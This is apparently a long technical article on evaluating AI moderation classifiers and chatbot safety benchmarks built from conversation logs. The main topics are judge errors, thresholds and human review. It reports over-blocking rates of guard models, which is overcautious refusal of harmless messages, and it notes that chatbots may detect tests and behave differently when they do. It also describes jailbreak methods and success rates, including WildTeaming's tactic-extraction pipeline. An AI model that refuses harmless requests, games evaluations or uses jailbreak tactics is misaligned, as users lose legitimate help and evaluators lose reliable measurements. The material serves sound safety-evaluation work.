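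The new categories are hard because unsafe content does not always violate the rule in question. In one example, the model must decide whether a text describes deliberate physical harm. A description of a kidnapping is unsafe but should receive a "no", since kidnapping is a separate category. A classifier that has learned only to detect unsafe content in general would flag it anyway.

The final Shieldstral combines the weights of both versions with those of a general instruction-following model. It scored 91.3 on the corresponding test set, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1, although the two had equal averages on ordinary benchmarks. The test content is synthetic, and real users' messages may not fit the categories so neatly. *GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 guardrail models across many domains and found a related pattern, in which models performed consistently within a domain but differently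 from one domain to another.

If Vicuna-moderator's operator decided to allow crime fiction, changing the prompt might help a little, but fine-tuning had taught the model to apply the old rule. GPT-4 had not been fine-tuned on that policy. The 2023 test used one fixed policy, so it could not reveal this difference.

### A fair test

An operator can test whether its own classifier matches a closed system in six steps.

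1. Freeze both systems. Record the version, prompt, threshold and reasoning setting, and save every output. Zheng and colleagues tested a service called "text-moderation-latest", and readers can identify the model only because they added that it was version 006. If the provider offers no fixed version, run both systems over the same few days.
2. Use one written policy for the annotators, the prompted model and the classifier's training labels. A service with fixed categories can't follow a custom policy, so compare it only on the categories that both cover.
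3. Decide beforehand how to count refusals and uncertain verdicts. Qwen Guard can answer "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". Harsh and colleagues found that it caught 84.0% of unsafe items if "controversial" counted as unsafe, and 46.8% if it counted as safe. The choice moved it from first to tenth of the 14 classifiers.
4. Collect fresh logs, written after both systems were finished, and sample them without regard to what either system flagged. People who cannot see the systems' verdicts should label them.
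5. Choose the largest difference that would be acceptable, then calculate a paired interval. The systems match only if the whole interval is within that margin.
6. Look for contamination, meaning test messages or close copies of them in the training data.

Step 5 is stricter than the usual practice of reporting that a difference is not statistically significant. By that standard a tiny test would be the easiest way to demonstrate parity, because its wide interval would almost always include zero. To estimate the number of messages needed, let d be the share on which exactly one system is right. When the two are about equally accurate, the interval is approximately

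±1.96 × √(d / n)

With d at 10%, an interval of ±5 percentage points for the difference in accuracy takes about 154 messages, and one of ±2 points takes about 960. These are minimums, since the observed difference will rarely be exactly zero. Comparing recall to within two points takes about 960 *violations*, which means drawing about 32,000 messages at random if 3% of messages are violations.

People don't have to label all 32,000 messages. When both systems give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements can make one more accurate than the other. The operator can run both systems on every message, then label all the disagreements and a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because recall and F1 depend on how many violations both systems missed. The operator should weight each labelled message by the number of messages it represents.

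If the log identifies users, the bootstrap should resample users instead of individual messages. One person's messages tend to resemble one another, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. A similar problem arises when many people paste the same jailbreak, and the operator can reduce it by resampling groups of near-identical prompts.

Outsiders cannot search a closed system's training data, so contamination is easier to check in one's own classifier. Some published scores now include a contamination warning. *Nemotron Content Safety*, a page in the documentation of the software company Mozilla.ai, has a "Contam." column beside its benchmark results and flags the score on Aegis, a dataset from the model's developer, NVIDIA.

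The references in a model's documentation can hint at whether it was trained on test items. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026) lists XSTest and WildGuardMix, which contains both WildGuard's training data and WildGuardTest. Artificial Analysis tested that classifier on XSTest and WildGuardTest. The references don't prove that NVIDIA trained on the test items, but they are a reason to compare the classifier's scores on these benchmarks with its scores on fresh logs. A large drop on the logs would suggest either contamination or that real traffic is harder.

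If an operator trained its own classifier to avoid sending logs to a closed system, sending new logs there for testing creates a privacy problem. The operator could use conversations from people who have agreed to this, though they may behave differently from other users.

If the policy is likely to change, the operator should also change a rule as a test, have people relabel the affected messages and run both systems again. A prompted model needs only the text of the new rule. The operator can test its own classifier before and after retraining, and record how many new labels the classifier needed to catch up.

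## Building safety benchmarks from the same logs

Researchers build two kinds of safety benchmark from conversation logs. The first tests classifiers, with a score based on how often they agree with the correct labels on logged messages, as in the human-labelled test half of ToxicChat. The second tests chatbots. The chatbot writes a new reply to each logged prompt, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether the reply is harmful. If the judge is a moderation classifier, its errors become errors in the chatbot's score.

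OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b as both a classifier and a chatbot. The ToxicChat score given above is a classifier score. As a chatbot, the model gave safe replies in 67.4% of difficult conversations about non-violent illicit activity, according to OpenAI's grading models. That figure matters little to an operator who wants the model only for moderation, and OpenAI advises against using it as a chatbot.

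### Fifty logged jailbreak attempts

Zheng and colleagues first counted jailbreaks in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They called a conversation an attempt if OpenAI's moderation service flagged any user message, and a success if it flagged any reply. GPT-4 had 368 attempts and 109 successes, while Vicuna-33B had 7,083 and 6,721. These counts are not a fair comparison because people asked different things of different models. Attempts made up 23% of the conversations with Vicuna-33B but only 3% of those with Vicuna-13B.

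For a fairer test, the researchers took the top five attempts from each of ten models and collected six chatbots' replies to all 50. They used version 006 of OpenAI's service to judge the replies. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Chatbot | Replies flagged, of 50 | Jailbreak success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 8 | 16% | 8–29% |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 18% | 10–31% |
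| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 17 | 34% | 22–48% |
| GPT-4 | 17 | 34% | 22–48% |
| Vicuna-13B | 33 | 66% | 52–78% |
| Alpaca-13B | 37 | 74% | 60–84% |

Vicuna and Alpaca, which had no dedicated safety training, were clearly more vulnerable than the other four. The order within each group is much less certain. The 18-point difference between Llama 2 and GPT-4 is borderline, with an interval of about 1 to 35 points if the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples.

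Zheng and colleagues report only the total number of failures, 17 for GPT-4 and eight for Llama 2. Both chatbots answered the same prompts, so comparing their results prompt by prompt could settle whether the difference is due to chance. If GPT-4 failed on all eight prompts that Llama 2 failed and on nine others, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. If the two failed on entirely different prompts, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to eight about 11% of the time.

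The intervals also assume that the 50 prompts are independent. Zheng and colleagues warn that similar jailbreaks appear in conversations with different models, so the top five from each model may include the same template several times. If the 50 prompts were only as informative as 25 independent ones, GPT-4's interval would widen to 19–54%.

Many of the prompts may not be jailbreaks in the usual sense. A prompt counts as an attempt only if the service flags it, so the benchmark can include a plain request for an erotic story and leave out a politely worded trick. It therefore mainly tests how chatbots respond to requests that a classifier already flags.

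### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge misses some harmful replies and flags some harmless ones. The observed rate therefore combines correct and mistaken flags, in proportions that depend on the judge's recall and its specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate):

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

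This formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is well known in epidemiology, where it corrects disease rates for imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. For GPT-4's observed 34%, with an assumed specificity of 0.98 and recall of 0.70, the result is

(0.34 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 47%

Zheng and colleagues did not measure the service's recall on these replies, but 0.70 is plausible. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that Detoxify flagged 3.91% of the chatbot's replies and that OpenAI's service flagged about 64% of those (2.50% of all replies). Some of Detoxify's flags were presumably wrong, so the service's recall could have been higher than 64%.

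The correction also widens the interval, from 22–48% to 30–67%, and that range assumes recall is exactly 0.70. If that figure came from 50 harmful replies that people had labelled, recall could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.81, which alone would move the corrected rate between 41% and 59%. With only 300 replies in the benchmark, it would be simpler for people to read them all. The correction is more useful when there are tens of thousands.

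Applying the same error rates to Alpaca gives an impossible true rate of 106%. A judge with 70% recall should flag about 70% of replies even if every one were harmful, but this one flagged 74%. The difference may be due to chance or to higher recall on Alpaca's replies. Recall may vary between chatbots because some comply in explicit language and others surround the same content with disclaimers or technical vocabulary, which makes it harder to detect.

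Such differences can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, specificity is 0.98 for both chatbots.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful replies | 40% | 50% |
| Judge's recall on its replies | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Observed rate | 37.2% | 26.0% |
| Corrected with a shared recall of 0.70 | 51.8% | 35.3% |
| Corrected with the chatbot's own recall | 40% | 50% |

Chatbot B is worse but looks safer, and the shared correction widens the misleading gap from 11.2 points to 16.5.

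Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. The judges in that study decided whether answers to exam questions were correct, but the arithmetic is the same. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with J, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Using one model's error rates for both could produce a confident estimate in the wrong direction, because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch.

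Fiedler therefore recommends checking J separately for each model, which requires people to label a sample of its replies. An alternative estimator, PPI++, was more stable in Fiedler's simulations. It takes the rate people found in a labelled sample of one model's replies and adjusts it based on how much the judge's flag rate on the full set differs from its flag rate on the sample.

The Rogan–Gladen formula does not help when the judge flags nothing. With perfect specificity, it then returns zero for any nonzero recall one assumes, so only independent labels can show how much the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing.

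### One classifier in every role

Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service to identify jailbreak attempts, select the messages for training Vicuna-moderator and judge the chatbots' replies. If the service tended to miss violations presented as fiction, few such prompts would enter the benchmark. Harmful replies to them would count as safe, so a chatbot could comply with every such request without its score getting worse.

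The problem is worse when the same service also supplies the training labels. Suppose people judge 100 replies in a log to be harmful, the service flags 70 of them, and a student model learns to copy the service exactly. The student's recall is 100% against the service's labels but only 70% against human judgement. If an operator used the student to block replies and the service to count the harmful ones that got through, the count would be zero, although 30 had reached users.

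When a moderation service selects a benchmark's prompts, having a different system judge the replies removes only part of the effect of the service's errors. For one test in the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI selected the 200 WildChat conversations in each category whose last user message had the highest moderation score. A separate automated grader then judged the new replies. That grader could detect harmful replies that the moderation service would have missed, but the test still lacked prompts that the service scored low.

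Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only Detoxify or only OpenAI's moderation service had flagged, and found that most were real violations. Counting a flag from either tool therefore raises recall, though violations that both tools miss still go undetected.

Another concern is that a judge may favor chatbots from its own company. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models made by four companies, including OpenAI. They acknowledge that it might have been "marking its own homework". Switching to another OpenAI model, o3, reversed the order of only five of the 105 pairs of models, but both judges could share a bias. A comparison with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, is more reassuring. For the 11 models in both rankings, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs.

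Human labels can make the benchmark less dependent on both the classifier that selects its prompts and the judge that scores the replies. People who read a random sample of the log can find prompts that the classifier would never have selected. They should also label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. That sample should include replies the judge passed, because labeling only the flagged ones would measure the judge's precision but not its recall. Estimating recall takes fewer labels on a jailbreak benchmark than on ordinary traffic, because harmful replies are more common.

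### From repeated templates to synthetic attacks

Zhao and colleagues identified the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in WildChat and noted that many of the jailbreaks users sent were exact copies of prompts circulating online. They counted a jailbreak as successful when either Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation service flagged the reply.

| Template | Uses | Users | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
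| A | 3,903 | 211 | 61.8% |
| B | 2,337 | 531 | 15.8% |
| C | 1,684 | 294 | 68.3% |
| D | 883 | 88 | 65.9% |
| E | 408 | 56 | 60.8% |
| F | 356 | 72 | 38.4% |
| G | 274 | 45 | 71.2% |

The average success rate depends on how a researcher counts repeated templates. It is 52% if every use counts equally, 55% if every template does, and 44% if each template is weighted by its number of users. The 52% figure describes the traffic an operator receives, while the 55% figure describes how well a typical template works. A benchmark can support both calculations if it includes each distinct prompt once and records how often it occurred.

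Template B had the most users and by far the lowest success rate. Developers may have trained their chatbots to resist such a famous prompt. The tools used to judge success may also explain part of the difference. Several of the other templates appear from their names to be for erotic writing, and sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's service flagged. A reply that gave dangerous advice in neutral language could be a successful jailbreak without triggering either tool.

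The researchers behind *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted tactics from the logs instead of reusing whole prompts. This is the method that supplied the disguised requests in WildGuard's training data, and it works as follows:

1. Collect single-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which OpenAI's service flagged the prompt or the reply.
2. Give each prompt to a chatbot with light safety training, and keep those that produce a harmful reply according to Meta's Llama Guard. About 16,850 prompts remained.
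3. Read about 200 of them to define 35 tactics, then have GPT-4 look for these and for new ones in the full set. GPT-4 found 105,438 examples, which fell into 5,688 clusters after the researchers grouped similar definitions.
4. Have a language model combine several tactics to disguise a plain request, and discard results that have drifted off topic or become harmless.

LMSYS-Chat-1M supplied 2,526 clusters of tactics and WildChat supplied 3,903. The combined total is 5,688, so only about 700 appear to be shared, although the exact overlap depends on how the researchers grouped the tactics. A benchmark built from one website's log could therefore miss many tactics that people use elsewhere.

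The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies. Its prompts are either plain or disguised, and either harmful or harmless. The harmless ones matter because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts alone. WildJailbreak is mainly for training chatbots, but researchers also use it for testing. Rao and colleagues, for example, compared moderation classifiers on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts drawn from its validation set.

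The two classifiers in the first steps limited which tactics the researchers could find. They excluded a jailbreak if OpenAI's service flagged neither side of the conversation, or if Llama Guard did not classify the new reply as harmful. Accepting conversations in which only the reply was flagged helps to catch subtle prompts. The researchers tested their own attacks with a different classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark.

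These tests also show that a benchmark can miss differences in how well methods find varied attacks if it stops at the first success. Against GPT-4, the method found a working attack for 79.9% of harmful requests, about the same as the 78.6% for PAIR, an earlier automated method. The tests also measured how often each method could find one, two, three, four or five different working attacks within 30 tries. Averaged over those five targets, the rate was 60.1% for the newer method and 44.9% for PAIR.

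### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from its own users' conversations. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company introduced them because recent models scored almost perfectly on its older tests. The new benchmarks include several languages and many long exchanges. Language models grade the replies, and the score is the share that do not violate OpenAI's policies.

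OpenAI built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a harassment score of 0.822, meaning that 17.8% of replies to the difficult harassment cases were unsafe. From a representative sample of traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of all GPT-5.5 replies might violate the harassment policy.

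Choosing prompts on which earlier models failed also biases the benchmark against those models, just as the 2023 test was biased against OpenAI's moderation service. A new model that is no safer overall can score higher than they do simply because it fails on different prompts.

Some categories also seem to be very small. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update on two models released that August, every extremism score is 0.906, 0.925 or 0.943, which would match 48, 49 or 50 safe replies out of 53. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.906 and its predecessor 0.943, a difference of only two replies if the category has 53 conversations. OpenAI does not consider this difference statistically significant. It also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and test sets change.

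The graders make mistakes too. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and attributed the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. In the GPT-5 card, a manual review of a significant decline in one sexual-content category found real but low-severity violations. Both investigations followed a poor score. A good score caused by missed violations would get less scrutiny, so reviewing only bad results tends to push scores upwards.

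*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Production Benchmarks predict what happens after release. It compared them with a method that takes random ChatGPT conversations, cuts each off after a user message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Among types of misbehaviour whose real frequency later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The Production Benchmarks did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

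The new method did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. Random conversations also contain few rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing even once in a sample of 100,000. A developer worried about rare but severe failures therefore still needs deliberately difficult prompts.

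### Realistic prompts and their drawbacks

A chatbot that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Prompts sampled at random from logs should therefore elicit more natural behaviour. A well-known jailbreak template may not have this advantage, even if it came from a log.

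Logged replies go out of date whenever the chatbot changes. In WildChat, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023. Generating new replies solves that problem, but the prompts also go out of date. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat prompts from 2023 and 2024 to predict how often recent models misbehaved, their estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. With WildChat, they correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would do better.

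Sheahan and Carroll found far larger errors for misbehaviour linked to agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. An old public log can still help test ordinary chat, but it contains little of the work that people now give to agents.

Recent private logs are more representative, but outsiders can't inspect them. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, removed identifying information and published only totals. This protects users, but other researchers can't check the prompts or relabel the replies. Publishing the conversations would let them do both, but it would also expose more personal information and let developers train their models on the test data.

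Researchers can limit leakage by setting aside test data before they release a log. Zhao and colleagues kept 14,743 conversations out of the public WildChat release for use in WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user tasks. Benchmark questions can also leak into a log when users paste them into a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from two widely used tests of general ability, so a developer who trains on the log may unknowingly train on those tests.

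In synthetic benchmarks such as WildJailbreak, the training and validation prompts draw on the same collection of tactics, so removing exact copies isn't enough. A model trained on one set may do well on the other because it has learned those tactics, even if every test prompt is new to it. Fresh logs are a better test of how it handles unfamiliar tactics.

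## Over-blocking, under-blocking and the choice of threshold

A classifier that does well on a benchmark can still raise mostly false alarms in use, because violations are much rarer in real traffic than in most test sets. The operator can adjust the threshold, but the best setting depends on how common violations are and how much harm each kind of error does.

### How prevalence changes precision

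Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If π is the prevalence of violations, then

precision = 0.90 × π / (0.90 × π + 0.05 × (1 − π))

The table applies this to 10,000 messages.

| Prevalence | Violations | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 7% | 700 | 630 | 465 | 58% | 0.70 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 498 | 8% | 0.15 |

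The classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate in all three rows. A prevalence of 7% is close to ToxicChat's, while 0.5% is several times the rate of self-harm violations that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic. At 0.5%, about 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. To make half the flags correct without losing recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

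A balanced benchmark, in which half the items are harmful, can therefore estimate recall and the false-positive rate, which the operator can combine with the prevalence of harmful content in its own traffic. The benchmark's precision, accuracy and F1 don't apply to that traffic. Recall and the false-positive rate apply only if the test items resemble the traffic. Harmless test questions that sound dangerous will overstate the false-positive rate, and very easy ones will understate it.

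Many balanced benchmarks are also too small for this purpose. Five false alarms on 100 harmless items are compatible with a true false-positive rate from 2% to 11%. At 0.5% prevalence, precision could then be anywhere from 4% to 17%. An operator can get a much better estimate from its own logs by running the classifier on a large random sample and reading only the flagged messages. Nearly all the traffic is harmless, so the number of wrong flags divided by the sample size is close to the false-positive rate.

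### Similar scores, opposite errors

When Lin and colleagues tested existing tools on ToxicChat in 2023, OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%. Most of its flags were right, but it caught only about one toxic message in nine. HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, had a recall of 77.3% and a precision of 6.3%. Flagging messages at random would have been slightly more precise, since 7.1% of the dataset is toxic. The F1 scores, 20.6 for OpenAI's service and 11.6 for HateBERT, are both poor but don't distinguish flagging far too few messages from flagging far too many.

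*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer match in accuracy from a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services. One of the audit's tests used ToxiGen, whose hateful statements mostly avoid slurs. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports a similar pair among general-purpose models. All figures are percentages.

| Test | System | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
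|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Google's moderation service | 62.7 | 39.1 | 35.5 |
| ToxiGen | Perspective API | 61.6 | 1.2 | 75.4 |
| Safety-Flag | Gemma-2-9B | 82.7 | 27.2 | 7.5 |
| Safety-Flag | gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7 | 5.7 | 24.9 |

Of the two commercial services, Perspective would benefit much more from a different threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance. On ToxiGen, the AUC was 82.9% for Perspective and 65.0% for Google's service. Perspective ranked the statements fairly well, but its threshold was too high for this material. Google's service often scored harmless statements above harmful ones, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

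Whether a classifier mainly over-blocks or under-blocks also depends on the data. In the same audit, OpenAI's service flagged 41.1% of harmless items and missed 8.9% of harmful ones on a set of short, explicit posts. On a set of posts that rely on stereotypes and implication, it flagged 9% of harmless items and missed 53.4% of harmful ones.

Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, combines about 200 items from each of seven existing datasets, roughly half harmful and half harmless. One of the seven is ToxiChat, a 2021 dataset derived from Reddit, which is different from ToxicChat, LMSYS's collection of chatbot prompts. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how the models perform on ToxicChat's logged messages.

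Llama-3.1-8B over-blocked the most, flagging 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B under-blocked the most, missing 54% of harmful ones. The prompt caused some of these errors. Hu asked each model to answer A to flag an item or B to pass it, then swapped the letters on three of the datasets. After the swap, Llama's false-positive rates fell from 97% to 33%, from 100% to 42%, and from 68% to 36%. On questions about everyday morality, OLMo went from missing 80% of immoral actions to missing 2%, but its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 73%. Operators who prompt a general model should measure its errors with the exact prompt they will use.

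Hu also tested four dedicated guard models, leaving out the everyday-morality dataset because it falls outside what they are meant to detect.

| System | Harmless items flagged (%) | Harmful items missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose models, average | 32.9 | 18.2 |
| Aegis | 18.7 | 16.7 |
| WildGuard | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8 | 34.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8 | 50.2 |

All four raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but the two with the fewest false alarms also missed the most violations. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are violations that its developers never meant it to catch. Those misses matter to an operator with a broader policy, but they don't mean the model fails at its own task. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlap with the datasets that share their names.

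One of the seven datasets, XSTest, tests for over-blocking. Its full version has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones for contrast. The harmless prompts include figures of speech, questions about historical events and requests for private details about fictional characters. In Hu's sample, five of the six general models caught every harmful prompt but flagged 21% to 97% of the harmless ones. XSTest is therefore useful for comparing false alarms, but its harmful prompts are too easy to reveal much about misses. It is also less useful for testing WildGuard, because Rao and colleagues modelled some of WildGuard's harmless training prompts on XSTest's ten categories.

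### WildGuard as a filter

Rao and colleagues also tested several classifiers as filters around Tulu 2, a seven-billion-parameter chatbot. They replaced the chatbot's reply with a refusal whenever a classifier detected harm in the prompt or the reply. The test used 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, all written in the style of jailbreaks. GPT-4 judged whether each final reply complied or refused.

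| Filter | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| WildGuard | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| MD-Judge | 25.7 | 4.4 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive version | 32.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1 | 0.8 |

The two versions of Aegis-Guard show the usual trade-off, as the stricter one stopped more jailbreaks but also refused over four times as many harmless prompts. WildGuard stopped more jailbreaks than either version and refused fewer harmless prompts.

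However, the WildTeaming method produced both the test prompts and much of WildGuard's training data, an advantage the other filters did not have. A version of Tulu 2 trained on WildJailbreak's training prompts reduced the attack success rate to 2.3% without any filter, so familiarity with this style of attack may account for much of WildGuard's result.

The 0.4% figure comes from one refused prompt out of 250, so the true rate could be as high as about 2%. The figure also applies only to this kind of prompt. WildGuard flagged 13.1% of the harmless items in Safety-Flag, where most of the datasets came from other sources. Neither figure is a basis for predicting how many ordinary messages WildGuard would block.

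### Setting the threshold from the costs

Suppose a message has probability p of being a violation. If a false alarm costs F and a missed violation costs M, flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and passing it has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, 1/11 (about 0.09) if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.8 if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Few operators can say exactly how much worse one error is than the other, but they can calculate the ratio implied by a threshold they already use. For example, a threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss.

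This rule requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of the messages with a score of 0.8 really are violations. Hu found that all six general models were overconfident. On average they were 94% confident in their decisions but only 74% accurate. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which takes the raw score s behind each probability and divides it by a constant T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

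The developer chooses T by fitting it to labelled examples. Hu's values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and they reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With T = 5.9, the value for Qwen2.5-32B, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.69. The ranking of messages by probability doesn't change, nor do any decisions at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, however, the classifier would no longer flag this message.

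Because Hu fitted T on balanced data, the operator must then apply the same prevalence correction as for Vicuna-moderator's training mixture. If 7% of real messages are violations, the odds that this message is a violation fall from about 2.2 to 2.2 × 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.17. That is a probability of about 14%, compared with the model's original 99%. The operator should still flag the message if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the two are equally bad.

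A well-calibrated classifier can still be inaccurate. Before scaling, OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B were nearly tied as the best calibrated of the six general models, but OLMo missed more than half the harmful items.

To compare whole systems, Hu uses the expected cost per message, in units of one false alarm:

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Of the six general models, OLMo is the cheapest when 1% of messages are harmful and λ is 1, 5 or 10. But the comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing, which costs π × λ. At λ = 10, OLMo costs 0.15 per message and flagging nothing costs 0.10. Flagging nothing is also cheaper at the two lower values. At this prevalence, OLMo becomes worth using only if a miss is more than 21 times as costly as a false alarm. For gpt-4.1-mini, which flags fewer harmless items, the figure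 is about 7.5. Real traffic contains more easy harmless messages than Safety-Flag does, so both figures are probably too high, but an operator should make the same comparison with its own error rates.

### Sending uncertain messages to people

Human review can be worth the expense when the classifier is unsure. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest option when R is less than both p × M and (1 − p) × F. For example, if a review costs 1, a false alarm 4 and a miss 20, the operator should pass messages with p below 0.05, block those with p above 0.75 and send the rest to reviewers. The range sent to reviewers narrows as review becomes more expensive, and eventually disappears.

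Hu simulated this by removing the half of the items on which each model was least confident. The average error rate was 15% on the remaining half, compared with 26% on the full set. For Qwen2.5-32B the error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, but for OLMo it fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because OLMo was confident about many of its mistakes. Temperature scaling can't help, since it doesn't change which items come first in the queue. Asking the models to state their confidence from 1 to 10 gave better-calibrated numbers than their token probabilities did, but those numbers were worse at identifying errors for all six models.

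Few operators could review half their traffic. With Qwen2.5-32B, reviewing the fifth of messages the model was least confident about reduced the error rate to 7.3%, which achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from reviewing half. Neither option catches violations that the model confidently passes, so reviewers should also read a small random sample of passed messages.

A second classifier can reduce the number of messages people have to read. Each flag from the classifier in the first example multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. At 0.5% prevalence, one flag raises the probability to 8%, and a second flag from an equally good classifier raises it to 62%. Requiring both flags lowers recall from 90% to 81%. These figures assume the two classifiers make independent errors, which is optimistic if they were trained on similar data.

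Sometimes nobody is allowed to read the messages, for example because the operator has promised customers that no person will. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, studied this situation at Microsoft. They gave a second model the message and the guard's decision and had it predict whether the decision was correct. They used 13 labelled datasets and held out each in turn, so they always tested the second model on data from a source it had not been trained on.

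The guard Granite Guardian was right 58% of the time. Given ten labelled examples, GPT-5.4 was 84% accurate at judging whether the guard was right. Because the guard's decision is either "safe" or "unsafe", identifying a wrong decision also gives the correct one. GPT-5.4 is therefore a moderator with 84% accuracy, and much of the gain may come from using a stronger model. The gains were smaller, 8.5 to 13.6 percentage points, for two guards that were right 68% and 69% of the time.

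Faulkner and colleagues also used smaller predictors to decide which of the guards' decisions to trust. With the best predictors, an operator that tolerated errors in 10% of the decisions it kept could keep 24–36% of a guard's decisions, depending on the guard. At 15%, it could keep 38–52%. The rest would have to go to a stronger model. The datasets consist largely of attacks, so these shares might be quite different on ordinary traffic.

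The researchers found these cut-offs using the correct labels, which an operator who can't read the messages doesn't have. The predictors' own probabilities are not a good substitute, because on new data even the best-calibrated predictor's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend their method for ranking decisions, not for estimating how accurate a guard is in use. The method was much less useful under a stricter form of privacy, in which the predictor receives only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of the message. At 10% error, the operator could then keep 14% of one guard's decisions and under 2% of the other two's.

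### Who bears the false alarms

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a tenth of harmless messages are in a particular dialect, and a classifier flags 30% of those but only 2.2% of the others. Its overall false-positive rate is still 5%, the same as in the first example.

Mentioning a minority group can be enough to trigger a flag. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's service 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. The services in their audit also tended to flag replies that argue against hate speech.

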